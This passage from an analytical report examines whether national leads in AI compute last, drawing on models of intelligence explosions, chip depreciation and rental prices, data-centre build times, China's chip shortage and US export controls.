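A single company would find it easier to coordinate, but it would start with few physical assets. Davidson values the world's productive capital at about $400 trillion. A company with $1 trillion of machines would need to double them nine times to overtake everyone else. To do that within a nine-month lead, it would have to double them every month. He expects doubling to take about a year just after AGI arrives, though he later decided that a company might have more time and better AI than he had assumed.

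### Limits to growth

Even a country that outgrew the world might not stay ahead. Davidson expects technology to reach its limits eventually, after which the leader would stop growing and others would catch up. To stay ahead, the country would have to use its temporary lead to take something others couldn't reproduce. His main example is energy in space, since less than a billionth of the sun's output reaches the Earth. It is unclear whether a country with 60% of the world economy could claim much more than 60% of these resources.

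Growth might also level off much sooner. Clancy and Naugle (2026), in *AI Sovereignty*, describe national AI capacity as following an S-shaped curve. Capacity grows quickly while chips, electricity, water and skilled workers are plentiful, then slows as one of them runs short. Each shortage prompts new investment, but power supplies and training programmes take time to expand. A country with plenty of chips could therefore stall for lack of electricity, and one able to draw on foreign resources would grow for longer.

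So far this is only a diagram of causes and effects that has not been simulated, so it gives no evidence about how high the limits are. But if these limits exist, they would determine the size of the final lead. If one country reached its limit at 100 units of compute and another later reached its own at 80, the first country's lead would end up at 25%, however early it had started. To keep a larger lead, it would have to keep raising its limits.

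### Would scarce compute slow AI that improves itself?

Self-improving AI accounts for nearly all the extreme outcomes in Sytsma's simulations, so the chance of such outcomes depends largely on whether AI's self-improvement could keep accelerating. In *Three types of intelligence explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill define an intelligence explosion as a rapid increase in AI capabilities that might follow once AI can design and build better AI. In a software intelligence explosion, AI would improve its own algorithms without any additional chips.

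Progress normally gets harder because researchers make the easiest discoveries first. Eth and Davidson argue that automated research could overcome this, because each improvement in AI would also improve the automated researchers looking for the next one. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) tries to answer a strong objection, which is that researchers have to test their ideas in experiments that use a lot of compute, so even a million automated researchers would achieve little if they all had to wait for the same chips.

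The dispute is over how well extra research labour can make up for a lack of compute. If the two are perfect substitutes, researchers can think harder and run fewer experiments, but if they are perfect complements, 100 times as much labour with the same chips produces no extra progress. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates that labour and compute are strong substitutes in its baseline model, but strong complements in a model that allows for the growing size of frontier experiments. Data on research compute and wages are too limited to show which model is right.

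*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) presents a newer model that separates the share of research tasks AI can do from the amount of research it can do with each chip. Both have to improve quickly. If AI only learned to do more tasks, a fixed number of chips would have to cover them all, and each task would get less computing power. If AI only did more research with each chip, the tasks that still needed people would delay the rest.

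Tadepalli expresses each kind of progress as a return, the number of doublings that come from one doubling of cumulative research. Progress speeds up in the long run only if both returns are above 1. The estimated return is 3.45 for capability (95% range 0.60 to 8.22) but only 1.07 for efficiency (0.45 to 2.52). With an efficiency return of 1.07, doubling cumulative research would eventually raise the pace of progress by about 5%, while a return of 0.45 would cut it by about a third.

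A software explosion occurs in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations. The result depends mainly on how fast efficiency improves. When the simulations are ranked by that speed, explosions occur in none of the slowest fifth and 85% of the fastest fifth. But the model includes only the compute that runs automated researchers, not the compute needed for training and experiments. If that compute is also a bottleneck, an explosion is less likely than in these simulations.

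*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* estimates that for AI progress to accelerate without more people or chips, each one-point rise on Epoch AI's capability index would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. Since coding agents appeared, the estimated gain has been about 9% per point. This estimate is rough because it relies on AI engineers' reports of their own productivity, but the gain has been growing.

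Acceleration might also be brief or narrow. AI may be best at improving the parts of a system whose results are easy to check, so progress would slow once the other parts became the bottleneck. AI could also become much better at improving algorithms without becoming equally useful to the rest of the economy. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) adds that physical work, such as making better chips, can only be sped up so much and would slow the whole process.

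If software can improve itself on a fixed stock of chips, a country with a small head start in algorithms could gain a very large lead, but a follower that obtained those algorithms could use them on a modest stock of its own. If experiments need ever more compute, a runaway lead is less likely, but stolen algorithms are less useful to a country without chips. A country with more compute would then have a steadier advantage, in proportion to how much more it had.

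Compute can also grow through the commercial loop that Phillips-Robins and colleagues describe, in which revenue from better AI pays for more chips. According to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, this is already evident at individual AI companies, though most of their spending still comes from investors. The same loop would probably work more slowly through a whole economy, according to the paper. For a country, it would also depend on whether the companies earning the revenue built their next data centres there.

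## How quickly does an early stock of chips lose its value?

An early stock of AI chips loses most of its share of the world total within a year or two, though the chips may remain useful for much longer. In the models where a compute lead keeps growing, the leader reinvests in hardware. If a country buys early and then stops, its chips lose value because some break down, newer chips do more for the same money and electricity, and the rest become a smaller share of a growing world stock.

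### How long chips keep working

Little public evidence exists on how soon chips physically fail, and much of it comes from companies that sell or rent them. According to Tom's Hardware's *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit*, an unnamed Google architect estimated in 2024 that a data-centre GPU lasts one to three years. But CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, has since signed a contract for Nvidia A100s that runs into 2029, and Nvidia's finance chief says A100s sold six years ago still run at full utilisation.

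The A100 came out in 2020, but some of CoreWeave's could be only six years old in 2029, since Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold about 190,000 A100s in 2023. We also can't tell from the contract how many chips CoreWeave expects to replace before then. Epoch AI says only that AI hardware generally lasts several years and that the exact figure is disputed.

### What newer chips do to older ones

Epoch AI's estimates of price, power and rated speed give a rough idea of how quickly newer Nvidia chips improve on older ones:

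| Chip | Speed (H100 = 1) | Price | Rated power | Computing per dollar (H100 = 1) | Computing per watt (H100 = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 (2020) | 0.32 | $12,000 | 400 W | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| H100 (2022) | 1 | $25,000 | 700 W | 1 | 1 |
| B300 (2025) | 2.5 | $43,000 | 1,400 W | 1.5 | 1.3 |

A buyer who waited about three years for the B300 could get an H100's worth of computing for about $17,000 instead of $25,000, saving about a third of the price but giving up three years of use. This comparison is based on computing speed and leaves out memory and the links between chips, which have improved more than speed has.

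An owner has reason to keep an old chip running as long as it earns more than it costs to run. Epoch AI estimates that a data centre draws roughly twice the rated power of its chips, so at an assumed 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, an H100 uses about 14 cents of electricity an hour. H100s rented for $3.28 an hour in September 2026, according to the Korean news report 정 (2026), *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*.

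Old chips are harder to justify keeping when electricity is limited, because B300s could do 2.3 times as much computing as A100s on the same power. But owners can't always replace them, because new chips may need new buildings, power equipment and cooling (Rajgopal, 2026, *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?*).

### When scarcity keeps old chips valuable

Rents for the H100 fell and then recovered as demand outgrew supply. One index dropped from $3.06 an hour in September 2024 to $2.36 in June 2025, according to Crosley's *GPU Cloud Prices Collapse* (2025). SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that H100 rents rose 40% in early 2026, when Anthropic's annualised revenue nearly tripled in one quarter and AI companies rushed to find chips. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) found that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them.

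By September, the H100 cost more to rent for its speed than the newer B200. The B200 has about 2.5 times the H100's rated speed and rented for $6.75 an hour, or $2.67 per H100-equivalent. 정 attributes the demand for H100s to companies that couldn't get enough newer chips. The H200, which has the H100's rated speed but more memory, rented for $4.56 an hour, so renters were also paying heavily for memory.

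The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, using price data from the firm Ornn, found in October that chip rents had risen since January, even for the A100. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* gives the increase as 160% for the H200 and 35% for the H100. *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026), a Russian report on the same data, gives 143% for the H200, 54% for the H100 and 9% for the A100. Asianet instead gives 9% to 143% as the range by which rents exceeded what six-year depreciation would predict, so one of the reports is probably wrong about what these figures measure. The Russian report adds that H100 and B200 rents were about 23% below their January level at one point in the first quarter, so a single month's price is poor evidence of how long a chip will stay valuable.

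The median listed rent for the oldest chips fell despite the shortage. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* tracks three groups of chips from October 2024 to November 2026. The median rose from $2.12 to $5.45 for chips released since 2024 and from $1.35 to $1.60 for those from 2020 to 2023, but fell from $1.77 to $1.06 for older chips. The mix of chips within each group changed over the period, so these aren't price changes for identical machines.

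Export controls create a different kind of scarcity. The price of restricted Nvidia chips on China's black market more than doubled in the first half of 2026, according to a Financial Times report cited in IntuitionLabs' *Data Center GPU Pricing 2026*. Old chips are worth much more to a buyer who can't get new ones, so a country that expects to lose its supplier has a good reason to buy early.

### What depreciation schedules reveal

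Large technology companies spread the cost of AI chips over five or six years, according to Mint's *Big Tech accounting creates a blind spot in the AI boom*. Managers estimate these periods, and their estimates affect reported profits. A $40,000 chip adds $10,000 to annual expenses if its cost is spread over four years, but $5,000 if it is spread over eight. Meta's 2025 earnings of $60.5 billion included $2.6 billion from assuming longer lives for its servers and network equipment. The investor Michael Burry estimates that the largest technology companies will understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028.

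Rajgopal argues that the fact that old chips still work doesn't settle this dispute. Depreciation spreads what a company paid for a chip over time, whereas the chip's resale price depends on the rents a buyer expects. Its replacement value, the cost of buying the same computing today, can fall quickly even while the chip runs as well as ever. For a country deciding whether to buy now or later, replacement value is more informative than a six-year accounting life.

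### A shrinking share of a growing stock

If the world's AI compute keeps growing 3.3-fold a year, the rate Stanford HAI reports, a country that holds 10% of it and buys no more chips would hold 3.0% after one year (10 ÷ 3.3) and 0.9% after two. If a tenth of its chips also failed in the first year, it would hold 2.7% instead of 3.0%, so growth elsewhere reduces its share far more than breakdowns do.

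The 3.3 figure comes from Epoch AI, which fitted a trend to quarterly chip sales rather than to the total stock. Its 90% range of 2.7 to 4.1 would leave the country with between 3.7% and 2.4% after a year. In Stanford HAI's figures, the stock also grew 3.3-fold between the third quarters of 2024 and 2025, from 4.98 million to 16.54 million H100-equivalents. More recently, Epoch AI found that quarterly sales have grown only about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023.

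When growth in chip sales slows, growth in the total stock takes time to slow too. Suppose the world bought 70 units of compute in the past year, which raised its stock 3.3-fold, from 30 units to 100. If sales rise 2.5-fold the next year, to 175 units, the stock grows 2.75-fold, to 275. If sales stay at 70, the stock still grows 1.7-fold, to 170.

The table compares an early buyer with a late starter. The early buyer holds 10% of the world's chips and stops buying. At that moment, the late starter, which has none, begins to buy 10% of the world's new chips.

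| World growth | Early buyer after one year | After two | Late starter after one year | After two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock grows 3.3-fold a year | 3.0% | 0.9% | 7.0% | 9.1% |
| Stock grows 2.5-fold a year | 4.0% | 1.6% | 6.0% | 8.4% |
| Sales grow 2.5-fold a year | 3.6% | 1.4% | 6.4% | 8.6% |
| Sales stay level | 5.9% | 4.2% | 4.1% | 5.8% |

The late starter overtakes within a year when the world stock of chips is growing quickly, but needs more than a year when sales stay level. An early stock would therefore count for more if the boom ended, though there is little sign of that yet. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom shipped Google-designed chips equivalent to 2 million H100s, more than the world's recorded stock at the end of 2023.

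China's H800s are a real example of a stock that couldn't grow. Nvidia made this version of the H100 for Chinese customers and sold about 116,000 in 2023, by Epoch AI's estimates, before US rules stopped the sales. The H800s had the same rated speed as the H100 and made up about 7% of the world's recorded AI compute at the end of that year, but 0.7% by September 2025. The chips still had uses, and Stanford HAI counts four notable AI models trained on them.

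A falling share of the world's chips mainly hurts a country that is competing with others, for instance to train the best model. A hospital that runs an AI model on its own chips loses nothing when another country buys more.

### Supercomputers at American universities

American universities provide some evidence of how quickly the benefits of compute fade. *High Performance Computing Instrumentation and Research Productivity in U.S. Universities* (Apon, Ngo and colleagues, 2010) uses data on about 200 of them from 1993 to 2007. It identifies investment in large machines by whether a university appeared on the Top 500, a twice-yearly list of the world's fastest supercomputers. About half had appeared on it at some time.

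The study compared each university with its own average, which removes lasting differences such as wealth. It then estimated how grants from the National Science Foundation (NSF) and published papers changed with each extra point on a measure of the university's presence on the list:

| Outcome | Same year | One year later | Two years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSF funding | +$2.4 million | No clear effect | −$3.1 million |
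| Published papers | +60 | No clear effect | −63 |

Apon and colleagues suggest several reasons for the reversal. For example, the data count a multi-year grant only in the year the NSF awards it, and a good first year raises the average, which makes later years look poor by comparison. The researchers conclude that universities benefit from modest but consistent investment.

The estimates support that conclusion only weakly. For a university that stayed on the list every year, all three effects would apply at once, adding up to about 10 more papers but $2 million less in funding. Those totals include the middle effects, which are statistically unclear. The case for consistency relies more on simple correlations, which show that funding and papers were more closely related to the number of lists a university appeared on than to its ranking. But universities that win grants can also afford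 supercomputers. The study corrected for funding and papers influencing each other, but not for the possibility that successful universities buy more machines.

*Assessing the Effect of High Performance Computing Capabilities on Academic Research Output* (Apon, Ngo and colleagues, 2014) compared how efficiently university departments with and without local supercomputers produced research. Departments with them were more efficient in chemistry, civil engineering, physics and history, but not in computer science, economics or English. HPCwire's *Making the Case for HPC Just Got Easier* (2015) reports that chemistry departments with access were twice as efficient as those without, and civil engineering departments were 35% more efficient. The supercomputers may not explain all of these gains, since historians made little use of them and universities that had them probably had other advantages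 too.

These results apply only partly to countries. Universities compete for limited NSF money, and a machine drops off the Top 500 as others install faster ones, much as a country's share of compute shrinks when others buy chips. But a country that uses AI to improve its own public services doesn't face the same competition, so its benefit could last longer.

In *Impacts of academic R&D on high-tech manufacturing products*, Le and Tang compared 28 countries from 1991 to 2005 and found a link between supercomputer capacity and high-tech output. But they used supercomputer capacity as a stand-in for investment in high-tech research, so their result doesn't show how much of the link comes from the computers and how much from the research around them.

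### What outlasts the chips

Much of an AI data centre's cost goes into equipment that its owner will replace within several years. Servers account for about 60% of Alphabet's planned capital spending, according to Mint's *Big Tech’s spending spree is about far more than capex*. Companies write off servers and networking equipment over five to six years and the rest of a data centre over longer periods.

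A grid connection can support more computing power as chips improve. If chips use half of a site's electricity, a 100-megawatt connection can run about 71,000 H100s. The same connection can run A100s with the combined computing power of about 39,000 H100s, or B300s with that of about 90,000 H100s.

Even so, a country whose data-centre capacity stays fixed loses share as the world total grows. According to Stanford HAI, the world's AI data-centre capacity grew from 10.3 gigawatts in the third quarter of 2024 to 27.3 gigawatts a year later. A country that started with 10% of that capacity and added nothing would have fallen to 3.8%.

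Among the largest data centres, a single early project stays ahead only briefly. According to Epoch AI, the computing capacity of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, and several companies have held the record. Colossus 1 held it in late 2024 and soon lost it, but Anthropic now uses the site. The owner of Colossus 1, SpaceXAI, later built Colossus 2, the current record holder. One company's success is weak evidence, but it fits the idea that experience in building data centres gives a longer-lasting advantage than the first machines do.

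Skilled staff can run several generations of chips, though they can also move abroad. Good relations with suppliers might secure earlier deliveries in a shortage. Software habits last too, but may help the supplier more than the country, because engineers who have written programs for Nvidia's chips find it harder to switch to another maker's.

An early purchase of chips could therefore matter if the country has valuable work for them immediately or expects to lose access to new ones. An early start on power, sites and skills could matter for longer, provided the country keeps buying chips.

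## What lets a country keep adding compute?

To keep adding compute, a country needs new chips, electricity, building permits and money. Money is available from many sources and governments issue their own permits, but only a handful of companies make the chips. A lead in hosting data centres can disappear within a year or two. China's shortage of advanced chips is the best example of a lasting gap, though US export controls do much to maintain it.

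### The inputs and their suppliers

An AI chip combines a logic die, which does the calculations, with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which stores data and quickly feeds it to the logic die. Advanced packaging joins the two. The scarcest of these three inputs limits the number of finished chips, as IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) explains, so extra logic dies don't yield more chips without enough HBM.

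| Input | Main suppliers | Recent shortage |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced logic | TSMC, with almost 90% of leading-edge capacity | Demand for 3-nanometre wafers about three times capacity in late 2025 |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron | Sold out through 2026 |
| Advanced packaging | Mainly TSMC | Oversubscribed until at least mid-2026 |
| Electricity | Utilities, or generators on site | Waits of one to ten years for a grid connection |
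| Permits | The host's own authorities | Varies widely, even within a country |
| Capital | Technology companies, lenders, investment funds and governments | Little for companies that build from their profits |

According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), packaging was the main constraint on AI chip production in late 2024 and early 2025. TSMC then expanded its packaging lines, and memory became the main constraint, which it will probably remain until at least the end of 2027. Memory's share of the cost of an AI chip's components rose from about half to two-thirds in two years.

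AI companies can get more logic wafers by outbidding the makers of phones and PCs. The four leading American AI chip designers used only about 11% of the world's advanced wafers in 2024 and 2025. But nearly all high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging is already used for AI chips, so expanding the supply of either requires new factories.

Even rich buyers can't always get all the supply they want. Customers have offered to pay for new production lines at SK Hynix, and IFP cites reports that TSMC couldn't give Google all the packaging it requested. Nvidia had booked more than half of TSMC's packaging output for 2026. A government that decides late to buy chips has to wait behind earlier buyers or depend on how Nvidia allocates its supply.

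Adding compute is also expensive. Phillips-Robins and colleagues expect companies and governments to spend almost $1 trillion on data centres in 2026. At that rate, a country would need about $100 billion a year to get a tenth of the new capacity. Much of that money could come from abroad. For example, the Emirati fund MGX is backing a planned data centre in France.

Getting a lot of electricity to one site is slow. In the United States, connecting a new power source to the grid took an average of five years in 2023, up from less than two in the early 2000s. Large transformers take more than two years to arrive, and GE Vernova, one of the biggest makers of gas turbines, is sold out through 2028. Many American developers therefore burn gas on site until they get a grid connection. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that this lets a data centre start running in 18 months instead of 30,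 but the power costs more, pollutes, and is difficult to provide for the largest sites.

Governments can shorten some of these waits without building anything. Grids have spare capacity except at times of peak demand. The International Energy Agency calculates that if data centres could cut their use of grid power 1% of the time, the United States and the EU could accommodate about 110 gigawatts of new ones. That is nearly four times the capacity of all the world's AI data centres in 2025. Texas lets power plants connect before it has finished upgrading its transmission lines. It connects projects in two to three years, compared with a typical five to seven elsewhere in the country.

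### What a year's delay costs

Phillips-Robins and colleagues built a financial model to compare how attractive ten countries are to data-centre investors. The ten are the United States, Canada, the United Kingdom, France, Germany, Finland, the United Arab Emirates, India, South Korea and Australia. For each country, the model calculates the same 100-megawatt data centre's income, minus costs and taxes, over 12 years, and adds an estimate of what the business would be worth afterwards. It discounts future income at about 6% a year. In the model, the American data centre is worth roughly $10 billion.

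| Change to the American data centre | Loss of value |
|---|---|
| One-year delay | $543 million |
| Electricity price doubles | $441 million |
| State tax incentives end | $338 million |
| Three-month delay | $178 million |
| 20% tariff on servers, with buyers paying 60% of it | $172 million |

A one-year delay reduces the data centre's value by about 5.5%, which is about a quarter more than the loss from doubling the electricity price. Electricity prices matter less than investors might expect because electricity costs less than 5% of revenue in the model's baseline. Cheap land and labour matter even less, since computing equipment accounts for 70% to 80% of the cost of building the data centre.

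Discounting accounts for most of the cost of delay. At a 6% discount rate, receiving every payment a year later would reduce the project's present value by 5.7% (1 − 1 ÷ 1.06). A late data centre therefore still earns most of what an early one would have earned. Delay would cost AI developers more because better AI and revenue reinforce each other, but Phillips-Robins and colleagues don't list this loop among the model's inputs.

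The estimated time from approving a data centre to running chips in it is 22 months in the Emirates, 24 in the United States, 34 in Britain, 40 in South Korea and 42 in Germany. The Emirates rank first for value, the United States second and Germany last. If American projects took a year longer, the United States would fall to fifth, behind the Emirates, Finland, Canada and India. If they took nine months less, it would rank first. A long war in the Gulf would drop the Emirates to sixth by delaying construction and raising the cost of building and insurance.

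An early lead in hosting data centres is easy to lose. In the model, a country's rank depends on how quickly it can approve and power new ones, not on how many it already has. India would overtake the United States if it could build as fast as the Emirates. Legislators in several American states, including Virginia and Georgia, have proposed bills to block new data centres.

The ranking is for a single data centre, though, so it is a poor guide to how many a country could support. The six Gulf states together generated about 800 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2023, compared with 4,300 in the United States.

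Phillips-Robins and colleagues call their conclusions tentative and have moderate-to-low confidence in the timelines outside the United States, which rely on a few projects in each country. Even the American timeline relies heavily on judgement. Twenty projects averaged 13 months with on-site power and 25 with a grid connection, but the researchers raised these figures to 18 and 30, partly because newer projects face longer queues. Without that adjustment, the United States would be faster than the Emirates. The timelines also leave out early planning and land permits.

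The model assumes that a data centre earns the same revenue in every country, but the researchers found that cloud prices in South Korea were 23% higher. In the model, 5% more revenue raises a data centre's value by 8.5%. At that ratio, 23% more revenue would raise it by nearly 40%, far more than South Korea loses through its longer wait. Prices there might fall as more data centres opened, but the example shows that demand can matter more than a shorter wait.

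### China's shortage of chips

The supply of chips is harder to change than the speed of construction. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will make about 1.5 million of them in 2026, while Nvidia will make 5.9 million. Nvidia's chips are also much more powerful, so Huawei's output will provide less than 4% as much compute as Nvidia's (880,000 H100-equivalents versus 23 million).

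Much of Huawei's output depends on foreign memory:

| Memory | Huawei AI chips in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 |
| Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled earlier | 430,000 |
| Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| Foreign HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 |

Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. If Huawei used only Chinese HBM, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

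The drop from 4% to 1% partly reflects a change in what the figures include. Using only Chinese HBM, Huawei would produce about 0.5% as much compute as Nvidia in 2026 and 1% in 2028, so the share that China can make without foreign memory is growing even as Huawei's total share falls.

In 2026 Nvidia has about 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory (HBM) as Huawei and gets 2.7 times as much computing from each gigabyte, so it produces about 200 times as much compute. By 2028 Epoch AI expects the memory gap to shrink to 11 times and the gap in computing per gigabyte to grow to 9 times, so Nvidia would produce about 100 times as much compute. After that, extra memory alone would help Huawei less, because its chips would be too weak to make full use of it.

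Huawei's chips are weaker mainly because its manufacturer, SMIC, can't buy the most advanced chip-printing machines. SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, while the TSMC process for Nvidia's new Rubin chips fits 224 million. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to stay three to four years behind Nvidia's through 2030.

Under optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory factories, Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030. That would be 12% to 18% of Epoch AI's forecast for Nvidia's output in 2028. If Nvidia's output kept growing at the pace Epoch AI forecasts for 2026 to 2028, Huawei's share in 2030 would be about 3% to 4%.

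McGuire reached a similar conclusion in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, using Huawei's and Nvidia's published plans. Even if Huawei made twice as many chips as the highest public estimates suggested, its output would fall from about 5% of Nvidia's in 2025 to 2% in 2027. Both forecasts compare only Huawei and Nvidia, and leave out other Chinese designers as well as Google and Amazon.

Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, illustrates this shortage. The site runs on Huawei's own chips and has about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, the largest American site, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI also estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to disruptions in semiconductor supply, such as a crisis over Taiwan. It made that estimate by tracing chips through the wider economy, so the figure isn't specific to AI.

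### How China could narrow the gap

China generated a third as much electricity as the United States in 2000 and nearly two and a half times as much in 2024. Its government can also override local opposition and speed up permits. Phillips-Robins and colleagues think China has more than enough power and land to run every chip it can plausibly produce. This advantage helps little while chips are scarce, but if the shortage ended, China could probably add data centres faster than the United States.

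The Chinese state has put more than $150 billion into the AI supply chain since 2014, and in 2024 it added a package worth up to $47.5 billion. The memory maker CXMT has benefited from the push for domestic supply. SemiAnalysis, whose figures Epoch AI uses, expects CXMT to increase the wafers it devotes to HBM from 5,000 a month at the end of 2025 to 100,000 a month in 2028. According to McGuire, American cloud companies still spend about seven times as much as Chinese ones, mainly because there are too few chips for the Chinese companies to buy.

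Huawei also tries to make up for weak chips by connecting more of them. Nvidia's standard system links 72 chips, and Huawei planned to ship one with 8,192 in late 2026. Every chip in Nvidia's system can exchange data with every other at full speed, but in Huawei's, data travelling between distant chips passes through shared links that can become congested. Performance therefore depends on how well the software keeps related work on neighbouring chips. Large clusters might let China train better models with the chips it has, but they don't increase the number of chips.

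Software is another weakness that might improve. When DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's chips, it couldn't complete a run even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia's chips. But as more Chinese developers have to use Huawei's chips, they will find faults that Huawei can fix.

Inference, or running a trained model, often depends more on memory bandwidth (how fast data moves in and out of memory) than on computing speed. Huawei's output with Chinese HBM would be 3.2% of Nvidia's in 2028 when measured by memory bandwidth, compared with 1% when measured by computing speed. China's disadvantage may therefore be smaller in inference than in training.

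Huawei plans in the long term to stack layers of logic, which would fit more transistors into the same area without better lithography machines. Export controls don't cover much of the equipment for joining the layers. Huawei has already applied the method to phone chips, but a large AI chip produces much more heat and is more likely to contain a defect. Huawei plans its first stacked AI chip for 2030, two years after Nvidia's is due.

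### US export controls

In October 2022 the US government banned sales to China of AI chips at least as capable as Nvidia's A100. Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024) describes a December 2024 rule that extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and more chipmaking equipment. Chinese buyers stocked up before the memory controls took effect, and Samsung shipped them an estimated 7 million HBM stacks that December alone.

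Washington then loosened the controls. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, and a rule in January 2026 let officials approve sales case by case. The conditions included independent testing in the United States and a cap on sales to China at half the number of chips sold to American customers for domestic use (Financial Express, *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China*, 2026). Chips that passed through the United States on their way to China also faced a 25% tariff.

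IFP estimated that the rule could allow exports of up to a million chips, with about four times the compute that China could manufacture itself in 2026. A million H200s have the same rated speed as a million H100s, only slightly more than Epoch AI later estimated for Huawei's 2026 output. The two comparisons differ so much partly because Epoch AI's figure includes chips with foreign or slower memory.

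Making new H200s also uses components needed for chips that American customers want. If the supply of memory is fixed, making 100,000 H200s for China could delay about 75,000 of Nvidia's more powerful B200s. The United States would then lose 1.7 times as much computing power as China gained. IFP found only weak evidence of such a loss when Nvidia sold H200s it already had in stock.

Few H200s reached mainland China. In July, a senior commerce official told Congress that exports had been "minimal" (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). In August, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported that a limited number had arrived but that Chinese chips had already taken over the market. By November, about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting Beijing's permission to enter the mainland.

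Nvidia stopped shipping them that month without giving a reason, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. It had sold China $2.4 billion of H200s and related chips in the previous quarter. At the $27,000 per chip that IFP cites, $2.4 billion would buy about 89,000 H200s, so that quarter's sales can't account for most of the chips in Hong Kong.

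Beijing did much to keep H200s out of China in 2026, after Washington had agreed to let them in. McGuire had interpreted China's earlier refusal of a weaker Nvidia chip as a tactic to get better ones. That explanation is less convincing now that China has restricted imports of the better H200 too, though China could be holding out for something still more powerful. Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China* attributes the restrictions to a wish to depend less on American technology.

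The newest US rule took effect on 19 November 2026 and tightened the controls again, mainly by requiring licences for data centres abroad that serve Chinese companies. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that officials will count linked data centres together, so an operator can't avoid the limit by spreading a customer's work over several sites. The rule can also apply to chips already installed abroad if the owner starts using them to serve Chinese companies. It exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops and social media, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

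Under the rule, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also now need US licences for advanced chips unless the buyer is American. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds that the Emirates need them too, except for deals among preapproved companies. A country with fast permits and cheap power could still have to wait for a US licence.

The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the rule might cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion in 2027, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, expects no effect on total revenue because other customers are waiting for chips. If Kress is right, the rule would widen the gap by moving compute from Chinese companies to their competitors.

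### A gap that depends on policy

America's lead in the compute it can use probably depends partly on export controls rather than sustaining itself. McGuire estimated that three million H200s, about 9% of the computing power Nvidia would produce in 2026, would give China more compute that year than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029. A change in licensing policy could thus give China the equivalent of two or three years of progress in its domestic chip industry.

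The lead in making chips is more durable. TSMC and the big memory makers use the income from each generation of chips to develop the next, and their engineers learn from producing at a scale that Chinese factories can't match. If Chinese companies could buy Nvidia's chips freely, Huawei would lose customers, and its chips might improve more slowly. Lifting export controls could help China catch up in compute but leave it further behind in chipmaking. Nvidia made a similar argument when it lobbied to sell H200s to China, although it also stood to profit from the sales.

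Export controls probably encourage China to replace foreign chips, but how much is unclear. China's state investment in chipmaking began in 2014, eight years before the ban on advanced AI chips, so some of the recent progress would have happened anyway. The controls on chipmaking equipment also slow the substitution that the chip ban encourages.

In terms of Sytsma's model, controls lower the rate at which a hardware lead fades. If they cut that rate from 20% a year to 10%, the log gap would take about seven years to halve instead of three and a half. The lead would still fade unless reinvestment outweighed the decay, and it would fade faster again if the controls ended.

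Washington also has to keep the controls in place, and within a year it both loosened and tightened them. Allied governments have to restrict equipment from their own companies too. China can retaliate by restricting the minerals it supplies, such as gallium and germanium. NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* reports that China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures over the November rule, days before the suspension of China's ban on exporting these minerals to the United States was due to expire.

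## Did early leads in earlier technologies last?

Some early leads in earlier technologies lasted for most of a century, while others passed to latecomers within a decade or two. Most of the lasting leads involved something people had to use locally or know-how that spread slowly. People can use compute located abroad, so a country that only hosts it is less likely to gain a lasting lead. Chipmaking is closer to the lasting cases, because its know-how spreads slowly and the United States and its allies withhold equipment from China.

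### Two theories of technological power

One theory holds that countries become great powers by dominating leading sectors, the fast-growing new industries of their time, such as cotton textiles in the eighteenth century and chemicals in the nineteenth. A 2024 book review from the IMF credits historians such as Paul Kennedy with popularising it. The Foundation for American Innovation's *From Laboratory to Hegemony* quotes the political scientist Daniel Drezner's summary of the theory, in which dominance comes from "a near-monopoly on innovation in leading sectors". The theory implies that countries should try to reach the AI frontier first and keep rivals away from it.

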